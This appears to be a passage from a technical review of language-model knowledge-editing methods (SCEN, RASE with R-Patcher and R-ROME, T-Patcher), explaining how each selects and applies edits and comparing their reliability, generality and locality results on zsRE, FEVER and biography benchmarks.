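At inference, SCEN stacks the indexing neurons into a matrix with one row per edit, so a single multiplication gives all the activations. If the largest activation exceeds a threshold θ, the layer uses the corresponding expert in place of V.

Suppose the model has three edits, the second about Namibia, and the threshold θ is 0.65. The question "Which city is Namibia's capital?" might give the activations (0.12, 0.91, 0.30). The largest, 0.91, is above the threshold, so the layer computes u·V₂. The question about Botswana might give (0.08, 0.41, 0.22). The largest, 0.41, is below the threshold, so the layer computes u·V as it did before any edit.

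SCEN uses the activations only to select an expert, not to scale its effect. It applies only the expert with the highest activation, so if the activations were (0.12, 0.91, 0.88), the third expert would have no influence. An expert selected at 0.66 has the same effect as it would at 0.99. A rephrasing that scores just above the threshold therefore gets the full correction, whereas a weakly firing T-Patcher patch may leave the wrong answer in place. However, an unrelated question that scores just above the threshold also gets the full effect of an expert trained for something else.

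Taking the maximum protects edited questions better than unrelated ones, because an edited question normally has its own neuron, which can score higher than any other neuron that fires by mistake. Only the threshold protects unrelated questions, since they have no neuron of their own.

SCEN's design borrows from the mixture-of-experts layer, a common component of large language models in which a router scores all the experts for each token. The router sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores and usually weights their outputs by those scores. The router and experts train together on the same data, so the router can learn which expert gives better predictions. SCEN instead trains its indexing neurons after the experts, using losses that don't involve the model's answer, so the neurons learn only which question belongs to which edit.

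Training separately makes it easy to add edits. A jointly trained router keeps changing as new data arrives, and may start sending an old question to a different expert. *LEMoE* (2024), which presents a mixture-of-experts editor, measures the share of each expert's training inputs that go to each of the other experts at test time. In SCEN, old experts and neurons stay as they were, so an old question can go to the wrong expert only if a newer neuron scores higher on it, which the losses train each new neuron not to do.

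### Results on zsRE

Yao, He and colleagues tested SCEN on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They trained each model on 10,000 zsRE questions and then asked it 10,000 others. The questions it got wrong became the edits, with three rephrasings of each to test generality. To test locality, they took 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and counted how many it still got right after editing.

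The SCEN paper compares SCEN with fine-tuning the feed-forward part of one layer and with GRACE, which stores a vector for each edit and applies the edit to inputs within a set distance of that vector.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 200 | Fine-tuning | 98.0% | 93.0% | 48.6% |
| | GRACE | 94.5% | 38.2% | 99.9% |
| | SCEN | 100.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
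| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 87.3% | 38.7% |
| | GRACE | 90.0% | 33.8% | 99.9% |
| | SCEN | 96.2% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, 200 | Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 86.7% | 48.8% |
| | GRACE | 90.0% | 40.6% | 100.0% |
| | SCEN | 99.5% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, 1,000 | Fine-tuning | 90.8% | 83.0% | 34.9% |
| | GRACE | 92.6% | 38.2% | 100.0% |
| | SCEN | 98.0% | 76.1% | 70.2% |

Fine-tuning learns the edits and most of their rephrasings but changes more than half of the model's other answers. GRACE keeps nearly all the other answers but misses most rephrasings. SCEN has the best reliability in all four settings and falls between the two on generality (rephrasings) and locality (other answers). After 200 edits, adding a KL penalty raised fine-tuning's locality on the 7B model to only 55.7%. T-Patcher, which the first version of the paper had left out as too slow, reached 62.9%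 on the 7B model and 55.8% on the 13B model.

The comparison with GRACE uses only one distance setting, 3.0. A larger distance would normally catch more rephrasings but also more unrelated questions, so these numbers reflect only one balance between the two. GRACE did far worse on the same model, Llama-2-7B, in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024), where it answered none of the rephrasings correctly after 1,000 zsRE edits.

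As the number of edits grew from 200 to 1,000, SCEN's reliability on the 7B model fell from 100% to 96.2%, so about 38 edits no longer worked. No expert can overwrite another, and the first 200 experts all gave the right answer when tested. The most likely cause is therefore that some questions went to the wrong expert or to none.

Generality fell further, from 90.0% to 80.2%. With more neurons, a rephrasing is more likely to go to the wrong expert. Later neurons also train against more negative examples, which may make them too narrow to recognize rephrasings of their own edits. The published scores don't separate these two errors.

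### Where the lost locality comes from

SCEN keeps the model's original weights frozen, so if no activation exceeds the threshold, every layer uses those weights and the model gives exactly its original answer. The model answered all 1,000 locality questions correctly before editing. If it gets one wrong afterward, an expert must have been activated by a question it wasn't meant for.

This happened on about 167 of the 1,000 questions after 200 edits on the 7B model, and on about 298 after 1,000 edits on the 13B model. These are minimum figures, because an expert that fires wrongly may still give the right answer. Each expert starts as a copy of V and is trained on one example, so it may still answer many other questions correctly.

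Between 200 and 1,000 edits, locality stayed level on the 7B model and fell to 70.2% on the 13B model. If each neuron had the same small, independent chance of firing on an unrelated question, a locality of 83.3% after 200 edits would have fallen to about 40% after 1,000. One possible reason why locality held up better than this is that the early neurons, which had few or no negative examples, cause a large share of the false firings. Another is that several neurons fire on the same question, which spoils only one answer.

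Shared wording is a plausible trigger. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues found that a language model's internal vectors often place two prompts close together because they share words, even when they ask about different things. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own rephrasing, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In an early layer of Llama-2-7B, the unrelated prompt was closer than the rephrasing in 11% of 500 test cases, and the problem was worse in the middle layers.

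Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues studied editors that measure distances, including GRACE, but did not test SCEN. Unlike a plain distance, an indexing neuron can learn from its negative examples to ignore a template that its edit shares with earlier ones. But its score still depends heavily on similarity to one stored vector, and its training includes no rephrasings and no deliberately chosen lookalikes. When the researchers trained a small network on both kinds of example to rearrange the vectors, the 11% fell to zero.

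This also makes SCEN's locality test harder than the usual one for zsRE, which uses questions from a separate collection of search queries. SCEN's 1,000 test questions come from zsRE itself, so with 200 or more edits, many of them probably share a template with an edited question, as the Botswana question does with the Namibia question.

### Changing the losses and the threshold

In the August revision, Yao, He and colleagues removed the losses one at a time, with 200 edits on the 7B model.

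| Losses used | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 100% | 93.8% | 73.7% |
| Activation and deactivation | 100% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| All three | 100% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Even when SCEN uses only the activation loss, which doesn't train neurons to stay inactive on other questions, every edit works and almost three-quarters of the other answers are preserved, compared with 7% for T-Patcher on BART-base without its memory loss. The two tests use different models and data, and false activations also have different effects, because SCEN never adds together the outputs of wrongly activated experts. The result also fits the view of the neuron as a stored vector. Training on the activation loss alone leaves the neuron close to a copy of the edited question's vector, and the threshold then separates similar questions from dissimilar ones.

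The deactivation loss raises locality by 8.4 points but lowers generality by 3.2. The margin loss adds only 1.2 points, which is unsurprising because it changes activations in the same directions as the other two losses.

The threshold involves the same trade-off. Yao, He and colleagues varied it from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01. Raising it lowered reliability and generality and improved locality, though these scores changed relatively little in the lower half of the range. The full range corresponds to inputs to the sigmoid of only about 0.41 to 0.85, so the test doesn't show how SCEN behaves with a much looser or stricter threshold.

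### Which matrix and which layer

The researchers also tried other matrices as experts. Retraining the down-projection matrix gave the best average of the three scores. An expert in the first half of the feed-forward layer reached 96.5% reliability, 83.2% generality and 86.7% locality. An expert in the attention layer had lower reliability (90.0%) and generality (77.3%) but higher locality (92.0%). A weaker edit does less damage when the wrong question activates it, so the higher locality may not mean that the right expert was activated more often.

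They then tried the edits in each even-numbered layer of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. In the lower layers, the edits hardly took effect and locality stayed high. From layer 16 upward, reliability was high and the other two scores varied little. Yao, He and colleagues conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the later layers.

The experiment can't establish that, because it moved the expert and the indexing neuron together. An edit in a low layer could fail because the expert can't change the answer from there or because the neuron can't detect the question. The second explanation is plausible because the neuron reads the last token. If that token is always the same closing marker, its vector contains little about the question until enough attention layers have added that information. Neurons that seldom fire would produce failed edits with high locality.

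Research on newer models supports this. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared last-token vectors across the layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The vectors separated rephrasings from lookalike prompts more reliably only in the later layers. An edit may therefore work best at the layer where the vector contains enough information about the question to distinguish it from others.

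More generally, the layer where an edit works best may not be where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared edit success with the results of causal tracing, a technique that restores a model's internal states one part at a time to find which ones bring back a fact. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The layer 16 result therefore helps in setting up SCEN on Llama-2-7B, but it is weak evidence about where that model stores its facts.

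### Correcting invented biographies

The second benchmark uses much longer texts, drawn from 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators had marked each sentence in them as accurate or inaccurate, and the edits replace inaccurate sentences with real ones from Wikipedia. Yao, He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the inaccurate sentences, the accurate ones and a sample of ordinary web text before making 200 edits.

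They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 20 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Method | Edited biographies | Accurate biographies | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 1.25 | 2.58 | 5.31 |
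| | GRACE | 3.67 | 2.31 | 4.79 |
| | SCEN | 2.93 | 2.28 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | Fine-tuning | 1.10 | 2.40 | 5.94 |
| | GRACE | 2.21 | 1.98 | 4.69 |
| | SCEN | 1.57 | 1.97 | 4.70 |

SERAC and MEND hardly learned the edits, leaving the 7B model with a perplexity of about 20 on the edited biographies. SCEN reduced this to 2.93, with almost no change in perplexity on the other texts. Perplexity is a more lenient test of locality than zsRE, where SCEN's result looks worse. A wrongly chosen expert that slightly shifts the probabilities in a long passage barely changes the average, whereas one wrong token makes a short answer wrong.

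Fine-tuning fits the edited biographies better than SCEN on both models. This is surprising because each SCEN expert learns only one text and can't forget it. Either the experts trained less thoroughly, or some texts went to the wrong expert or to none. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model would write the true sentence by itself.

### Several edits per expert

Storing a 45-million-weight matrix for each edit takes a lot of space, so Yao, He and colleagues tested whether edits could share an expert. They made 200 edits to the 7B model and assigned one, two or four of them to each expert and its indexing neuron.

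| Edits per expert | Experts | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 100% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Two | 100 | 86.5% | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| Four | 50 | 53.0% | 43.7% | 84.7% |

With four edits per expert, almost half of the edited questions get a wrong answer. An expert's limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause, given the results of the fine-tuning baseline. That baseline put all 200 edits, one after another, into the feed-forward part of a single layer, and 98.0% of them worked at the end. The feed-forward part has about three times as many weights as an expert, but it held 50 times as many edits as the most heavily shared expert.

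The neuron is more likely to be the weak point, and Yao, He and colleagues also blame it, arguing that one neuron can't model several different questions accurately. But the neuron has enough weights to separate the edited questions themselves. The 200 question vectors each have 11,008 entries, so they are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, some set of weights gives each of them any desired score, including high scores for four questions and low scores for the other 196. SCEN's training did not find such weights, and they might not work for rephrasings, which have different vectors.

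The experiment therefore shows that multiple edits can't share both an expert and its indexing neuron in SCEN's current design. It does not measure how many edits an expert could hold if selection were reliable. Testing that would require keeping one indexing neuron per edit and letting several neurons point to the same expert. This would save nearly as much storage as sharing both, because a neuron has 11,008 weights, about 4,000 times fewer than an expert.

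## How does RASE keep edits outside the model and fetch them when needed?

RASE looks for a matching edit by comparing texts, before the language model processes the question. SCEN's indexing neurons instead read vectors inside the edited model, so they can tell two questions apart only if that model represents them differently. To do RASE's matching, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) train two separate networks in *Improving Sequential Model Editing with Fact Retrieval*. If they find a match in the memory, RASE adds the stored change to the model, runs the model on the question and then removes the change. Otherwise, the base model answers as it did before any edit.

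RASE stands for Retrieval Augmented Sequential Model Editing. It needs another method to produce the changes it stores, and Han and colleagues tried two versions. R-Patcher stores patches like those of T-Patcher, and R-ROME stores the weight updates that ROME computes.

### What an entry contains

Each memory entry pairs a key with a value. The key is an embedding of the corrected fact, a vector that a network computes from a short text. The value is the change to the model. RASE also keeps the text of the edited question and a description of the fact. In the format used for zsRE, the Namibia edit's description would be "Namibia || What is the capital of Namibia? || Windhoek". For FEVER, the description uses a claim and its label instead of a question and answer.

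If a new edit's key is similar or identical to one already in the memory, RASE combines the data of both edits and trains one change on it instead of adding an entry. Han and colleagues don't specify how similar the keys must be, or what happens when the two edits give different answers to the same question.

### Patches for one question at a time

R-Patcher trains five neurons for every edit, however many tokens the model got wrong, and inserts them in the last feed-forward layer. It trains them only to produce the right answer, without T-Patcher's memory loss term. T-Patcher performed very badly without that term because its patches stayed in the layer and fired on almost everything. R-Patcher doesn't need it because its patches are in the model only while the model answers a question that matched their entry. Patches from different entries are never in the layer together, so their effects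 can't add up or cancel out.

This makes the match far more important, because if RASE fetches the Namibia patches for the Botswana question, they have not been trained to stay inactive.

A variant called "+Pt" also adds the fact description, without the answer, to the question as a prompt. The editor trains the patches on this longer input, and RASE adds the same description when a later question matches the entry. The model then receives the rephrased question "Which city is Namibia's capital?" together with "Namibia || What is the capital of Namibia?", which makes the input much closer to the one used in training.

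### ROME's update as one extra term

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the down-projection matrix V of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. Each edit needs two vectors. The first, k\*, is the intermediate vector that V receives for the edited subject, averaged over several short texts that end with that subject. The second, v\*, is the output that the layer should produce instead. ROME optimizes v\* until the model answers "Windhoek".

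ROME then computes a new matrix that turns k\* into exactly v\* while changing the layer's output for other text as little as possible. For any intermediate vector u, the new output is

u·V_new = u·V + s(u)·r

r = v\* − k\*·V

s(u) = (u·C⁻¹·k\*) / (k\*·C⁻¹·k\*)

Here r is the correction the edited question needs, and s(u) is the share of r that an input receives. For the edited question, u equals k\*, so s(u) is 1 and the output is v\*. The matrix C, which ROME estimates once from a sample of ordinary text, records which entries of u tend to be large. Its inverse gives less weight to what the edited question shares with most other text.

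Suppose k\* is (2, 1) and another question gives (2, 0). Without C, the other question would receive 4/5 of the correction. If the first entry is usually large (average square 4) and the second is usually small (average square 0.25), C reduces that share to 1/5.

This kind of update resembles a patch with value r and activation s(u), but it has no activation function to set weak responses to zero, so each edit slightly affects nearly every input. With ordinary ROME, these small changes build up in V as more edits are made. R-ROME avoids this by applying one update at a time. It computes the change from k\*, v\* and the shared matrix C, applies it for one question and then restores V. In GPT-2 XL, where R-ROME edits the 17th layer, V has about 10 million weights, while k\* and v\* together have only 8,000 numbers.

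### Training the two encoders

RASE matches sentences to facts using two encoders, networks that turn a text into a vector called an embedding. The fact encoder encodes fact descriptions, and the sentence encoder encodes questions or claims. Both start from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Han and colleagues train them in batches of 64 facts, each with up to five sentences that express it. They measure how close two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

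Each of the three training losses pulls matching embeddings together and pushes others apart, but they match different things:

- The fact loss encodes each fact twice with different random parts of the network switched off, and treats the two results as a match. The other facts in the batch serve as negative examples.
- The sentence loss does the same with the average embedding of all the sentences that express a fact.
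- The sentence-to-fact loss matches each sentence with its own fact, and is the only one that brings the two encoders' outputs into line.

The sentence-to-fact loss also includes a margin. Let p be a sentence's similarity to its own fact and qⱼ its similarity to another fact j. The loss can be rewritten as

loss = log(1 + sum of exp((qⱼ − p + m + n)/τ))

where m and n are margins and τ is a small number that makes the loss more sensitive to differences. The term n applies only to facts that come within m of the correct one.

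These constants act as soft margins, unlike those in T-Patcher and SCEN, which only reweight a loss. Suppose τ is 0.05, both margins are 0.1, and a sentence has a similarity of 0.80 to its own fact and 0.75 to another. That other fact alone gives a loss of about 0.3 without the margins and about 3.0 with them. The loss drops sharply once the gap between the two similarities exceeds 0.1, where n no longer applies, and is about 0.1 at a gap of 0.2. The margins should help with pairs such as Namibia and Botswana, where most of the wording is the same.

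### Deciding whether a match is good enough

For each incoming question, RASE computes the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and every key, and keeps the five highest scores. It treats the question as an edit if either of these conditions holds:

- the highest score is above 0.9
- the highest score exceeds the next one by more than 0.15, and the standard deviation of the top scores is above 0.05

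A rephrasing of the Namibia question might score 0.82 against its own entry and 0.55 or less against the others. It fails the first condition because its wording differs too much from the entry to score 0.9, but it passes the second because that entry scores well above the rest.

With these settings, the standard deviation requirement has no effect, because any question that passes the gap test also meets it. If the best of five scores is more than 0.15 above the next, it is at least that far above the other three, so the standard deviation must be above 0.06.

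The gap test has no minimum score, so an unrelated question whose two highest scores are 0.40 and 0.20 would pass. This error is most likely when the memory holds few entries. As the memory fills, the test becomes more likely to reject a valid rephrasing. For example, a rephrasing that scores 0.82 fails if another entry, perhaps a different fact about Namibia, scores 0.70.

To separate similar candidates better, Han and colleagues add a "two-way score". For each of the top five entries, this score is the sum of two similarities, one between the question and the stored fact and the other between the question and the text of the original edit. They then rank the entries again by this score and apply the same decision rule to it.

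The sums can be as high as 2, but Han and colleagues give only one set of thresholds and mention no rescaling. If 0.9 applies directly to a sum, two similarities just above 0.45 would pass. If RASE averages the two or doubles the thresholds, the test is far stricter. Anyone reimplementing RASE would have to choose between these tests, which would accept very different questions.

### Which encoder finds the right entry?

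Han and colleagues compared their trained encoders with BART-base and with Contriever, a general-purpose retrieval model. They also removed some of the losses.

| Encoder | Edited inputs recognized | Other inputs left alone | Correct entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 4.6% | 98.7% | 39.0% |
| Contriever | 91.4% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| RoBERTa, all three losses | 96.5% | 95.1% | 99.1% |
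| Without the sentence loss | 95.5% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Without the sentence-to-fact loss | 74.5% | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Fact loss only | 61.5% | 92.0% | 97.1% |

The sentence-to-fact loss contributes most. Without it, the encoders still retrieve the correct entry 95.8% of the time but recognize only 74.5% of the edits. Evidently, they often rank the right fact first but give it a score too low, or too close to the next one, to pass the decision rule. Removing the sentence loss makes little difference, lowering one kind of accuracy by a point and raising the other by about as much.

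Contriever does well for a model with no training on these datasets. The comparison may understate its ability, because encoders produce similarity scores on different scales and Han and colleagues don't report choosing new thresholds for each. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also uses an off-the-shelf version of Contriever to fetch edits, which it stores as text.

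### Thousands of edits on BART and BERT

For the two small models, Han and colleagues used the datasets and splits of Huang and colleagues. The longest directly comparable runs contain 2,766 mistakes by BART-base on zsRE and 1,231 by BERT-base on FEVER. "+Eq" is the "+Pt" variant with each edit also trained on rephrasings, and the ChatGPT row also builds on "+Pt".

| Data | Method | Generalization | Edit retain | Training retain | Test retain |
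|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | T-Patcher | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| | R-Patcher | 0.863 | 0.95 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| | +Pt | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.976 | 0.964 |
| | +Eq | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.976 | 0.965 |
| | +ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| FEVER | T-Patcher | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | R-Patcher | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.854 | 0.972 |
| | +Pt | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.867 | 0.973 |
| | +Eq | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.867 | 0.974 |
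| | +ChatGPT | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

On zsRE, R-Patcher generalizes better than T-Patcher and preserves more of the model's other correct answers, but it loses slightly more edits. All its patches worked when the editor made them (a success rate of 1.00), so the 5% that failed at the end probably reflect matching errors, where RASE fetched the wrong entry or none. Performance changed little with more edits. After 4,502 edits, the "+Pt" variant had an edit retain rate of 0.94 and a test retain rate of 0.957.

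R-Patcher preserves other answers better than T-Patcher only in the long zsRE run. After about 140 edits, its training retain rate was 0.953, compared with T-Patcher's 0.997. R-Patcher's rate was higher after 2,766 edits, which is odd because a fuller memory offers more chances for a false match. The gap test may explain this, because an unrelated question is more likely to have one entry that stands out when the memory is nearly empty. The difference may also be chance.

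SERA also keeps its edits in an external list, but it did much worse than RASE in the long runs, with a test retain rate of 0.694 on zsRE and 0.709 on FEVER. Since both methods store edits outside the model, RASE's advantage over SERA comes from better matching.

### A claim about Brigitte Macron

RASE's main weakness, seen on FEVER, is that it fetches patches for inputs it was not meant to edit. R-Patcher's training retain rate fell from 0.961 after 60 edits to 0.854 after 1,231, while T-Patcher's was 0.999 in both cases. The base model had labeled 94.6% of its training claims correctly, so a rate of 0.854 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%. RASE must have wrongly fetched a patch for at least 14% of the sampled claims. The true share is probably higher, because FEVER has only two labels and a wrongly fetched patch often gives the right one anyway.

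Han and colleagues attribute the drop to FEVER's many claims that differ by only a few words. One of their examples is the claim "Brigitte Macron is married to someone who is President of the French Republic." The closest facts in the memory, by their one-way scores, were these:

| Stored fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Brigitte Macron is the fiancée of Emmanuel Macron | 0.939 |
| Brigitte Macron is engaged | 0.917 |
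| Brigitte Macron was born on April 23, 1953 | 0.731 |
| *Peggy Sue Got Married* is a 1933 American film | 0.359 |

Being engaged to a president is not the same as being married to one, so RASE should not apply the edit to this claim. It does so because the top score, 0.939, is above 0.9. The first two scores differ by only 0.022, which might have indicated that several entries were about equally close, but the gap doesn't matter when the top score is above 0.9. A threshold of 0.94 would reject this claim, but it would also reject any true rephrasing that scores slightly lower and has a close competitor.

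The example also shows why the thresholds for the two-way score matter. The birth date is clearly a different fact, but its score is already 0.731, so a second similarity of only 0.17 would bring the total above an unscaled threshold of 0.9.

The training claims were affected far more than the test claims, where the rate was 0.972. Huang and colleagues created the edit set by splitting FEVER's original training set, so an edited claim and a slightly altered version of it can easily land on opposite sides of the split. The test claims come from a separate part of the dataset and probably include fewer near-copies of the edited claims.

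### Asking ChatGPT to check the match

Han and colleagues use ChatGPT to check the doubtful matches. They present the retrieved facts as a multiple-choice question and ask which one means the same as the input, with "None" as an option. If ChatGPT chooses a fact, RASE uses that entry. Otherwise, the base model answers.

On FEVER, this raised the training retain rate from 0.867 to 0.978. On zsRE, it brought both retain rates to at least 0.995 without lowering generalization. The improvement makes sense because the encoders must compress each text into a separate vector before comparing them, while ChatGPT processes both texts together and can detect that "fiancée" and "married" differ.

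RASE calls a second, much larger model for any input that meets one of the conditions on the score, the gap or the spread, so a question with no similar entry may not need the call. Even with this model, RASE's result on FEVER was slightly below that of T-Patcher, which doesn't need a second model. Using one is also hard to justify for a fact-checker as small as BERT-base, since an operator who can call ChatGPT about a match could ask it to check the claim itself.

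### R-ROME on larger models

The benefit of removing each change is clearer with R-ROME, because the method it is compared with lets changes accumulate. Han and colleagues tested R-ROME on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using zsRE.

| Edits | Method | Generalization | Edit retain | Training retain | Test retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ROME | 0.378 | 0.520 | 0.620 | 0.572 |
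| | R-ROME | 0.657 | 0.966 | 1.002 | 1.004 |
| | R-ROME+Pt | 0.754 | 0.972 | 1.036 | 1.007 |
| 5,000 | ROME | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.182 |
| | R-ROME | 0.646 | 0.946 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| | R-ROME+Pt | 0.736 | 0.948 | 1.133 | 1.012 |

ROME had a success rate of 0.937 over 5,000 successive edits, but only about a quarter of the edits still worked at the end. MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, kept almost none. R-ROME kept 94.6% and left the model's overall accuracy intact.

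Some of RASE's retain rates exceed 1, which Han and colleagues attribute to accidental corrections of questions outside the edit set. Since RASE never permanently changes the base model's weights, these corrections must come from fetched entries that were stored for other questions. A training retain rate of 1.133 is therefore also evidence of false matches, although they helped more often than they hurt.

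Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) independently tested R-ROME in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*. For 1,000 zsRE edits on GPT-2 XL, they measured 94.5% reliability and 68.0% generality, close to the original results. They also tested two larger models and up to 10,000 edits.

| R-ROME on zsRE | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
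|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 1 | 98.2% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| | 10,000 | 89.2% | 54.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 1 | 96.8% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| | 10,000 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 51.9% | 49.4% | 98.8% |
| | 10,000 | 45.9% | 27.0% | 91.2% |

These figures help separate editing errors from matching errors. On Llama-2-7B, R-ROME fails about half the time even with a single edit in the memory. Plain ROME does no better (53.5%), so the fault must lie in the stored updates themselves, which RASE can't repair. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is Llama-2's feed-forward layer, which has three weight matrices where ROME assumes two.

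On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, single edits work well, but generality falls sharply as the memory fills. R-ROME computes each update for the original weights, so an update is no weaker after 10,000 edits than after one. Most of the rephrasings that stop working must therefore fail to match their own entry. This fits the gap test, which becomes harder to pass as more similar facts are added to the memory.

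Chen, Zhang and colleagues criticize RASE's fixed thresholds, arguing that different questions need different thresholds. Their method, RECIPE, learns an extra vector and applies an edit only if the question is closer to the edit than to this vector. When they replaced the vector with a fixed threshold, average generality after 1,000 edits on Llama-2 fell from 92.3% to 86.6% and locality from 95.4% to 88.6%. They also changed how they trained the encoder in this experiment, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

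Even so, storing edits outside the model protects its general abilities. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2, the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 37.7 to 19.2 with ROME, but only to 37.5 with R-ROME.

### How fair is the comparison?

R-Patcher's highest generalization rates, 0.97, come from its "+Eq" variant, which trains each edit on rephrasings, whereas T-Patcher trains on the edited question alone. Han and colleagues also don't report whether the test used different rephrasings. The 0.97 rates therefore can't show that retrieval generalizes better than a permanent patch.

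The fact descriptions may provide similar help. In Han and colleagues' example, the description for the question "IPhone 14 was created by?" contains both that wording and "iPhone 14 is developed by". With "+Pt", the model may thus receive a second phrasing both during training and when it answers. For zsRE, they say they remove the answer from the prompt. Their sample FEVER description ends in the label "False", and they don't make clear whether they remove that too.

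The plain version of R-Patcher is the fairest to compare with T-Patcher, and its generalization rate is still higher, by about 5 points on zsRE and 10 on FEVER. Part of this gain probably comes from omitting the memory loss, which also raised T-Patcher's generalization. R-Patcher gets some of the same benefit with far less damage to other answers because it removes the patches after each question.

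The encoders also have an advantage. Their training relies on groups of sentences that the dataset already links to the same fact, although Han and colleagues call it self-supervised. A separate pair of encoders is trained on each dataset's training set. The edited questions are not in that set, but zsRE builds all its questions from a limited number of templates. The encoders can therefore learn which templates mean the same thing, and the same templates can appear in the test with different names. The original experiments do not show how well encoders trained on zsRE would match questions from real users.

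The timing of the generalization tests works against RASE. Huang and colleagues measured generalization just after each edit, whereas Han and colleagues measured it after the last edit, when each rephrasing has to be matched against all the stored entries. The T-Patcher figures in Han and colleagues' long-run comparison are identical to those in the original paper, so they presumably still reflect the easier test.

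Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found a mistake in the original code for the ROME baseline, which used two different versions of k\* in the same formula. This can make the denominator of s(u) very small and the update so large that a single edit ruins the model. Correcting the mistake raised ROME's efficacy score from 62.4 to 97.9 in 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits on GPT-J. However, they found no such edits on zsRE, so the mistake probably doesn't explain ROME's poor results against R-ROME. They call the corrected method r-ROME, which later papers, including *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), write as "R-ROME". The corrected method has no retrieval step and is unrelated to RASE.

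The tests also reveal little about how RASE handles facts that follow from an edit. In an example by Han and colleagues, the memory holds the facts that Lionel Messi played for Inter Miami and Kylian Mbappé for Paris Saint-Germain. RASE correctly fetches nothing for a question about the country Mbappé plays in, and the model keeps its right answer. But Messi's move to Miami also changed the country he plays in. RASE would probably fetch nothing for a question about that country either, so the model would still answer France.

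## Which of the three is most accurate, and can their results be compared?

The published results don't allow a ranking of all three methods. Yao, He and colleagues compare SCEN with T-Patcher, and two other papers (Han and colleagues; Chen, Zhang and colleagues) compare RASE with T-Patcher, but none of the three papers compares SCEN with RASE. On models with more than a billion parameters, SCEN and RASE both preserved more of the model's other answers than T-Patcher did. On BERT-base, and in the short runs on BART-base, T-Patcher preserved more than RASE.

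### The original results side by side

The table shows how each method did on zsRE in its developers' own tests, using the longest run of each basic version.

| | T-Patcher (2023) | SCEN (2024) | RASE with patches: R-Patcher (2023) | RASE with ROME: R-ROME (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | BART-base (139 million) | Llama-2-7B | BART-base (139 million) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) |
| Edits | 2,308 | 1,000 | 2,766 | 5,000 |
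| Stored for each edit | Up to five neurons | A down-projection matrix and an indexing neuron | Five neurons, a fact embedding and text | Two vectors, a fact embedding and text |
| Selection rule | Each patch's own activation | Highest indexing activation, if above a threshold | Similarity between texts | Similarity between texts |
| Reliability after the last edit | 97% | 96.2% | 95% | 94.6% |
| Generality | 81%, just after each edit | 80.2%, after the last edit | 86.3%, after the last edit | 64.6%, after the last edit |
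| Locality | Test retain rate of 0.948 | 83.8% of correct answers kept | Test retain rate of 0.975 | Test retain rate of 1.001 |

The four reliability scores are within three points of each other, but only T-Patcher and R-Patcher edited the same model on the same data. Their runs still differ, because Huang and colleagues made only 2,308 edits with T-Patcher, not the 2,766 that Han and colleagues list. Fewer edits were needed because earlier patches had accidentally corrected at least 458 mistakes. The 97% edit retain rate covers only the questions that received their own edit, so it would not change if a later patch undid one of the accidental corrections.

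### Three measures of locality

The locality scores use different measures, and the independent tests use a third. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 unrelated questions correctly before editing. After editing, it still answers 45 of those 50 correctly. Of the 50 it used to get wrong, it now gets 4 right, gives a different wrong answer to 16, and gives the same wrong answer to 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
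|---|---|---|
| Retain rate (T-Patcher and RASE) | 49 correct answers after editing, divided by 50 before | 98% |
| SCEN's locality | 45 of the 50 correct answers kept | 90% |
| Locality in the independent tests | 75 of all 100 answers unchanged | 75% |

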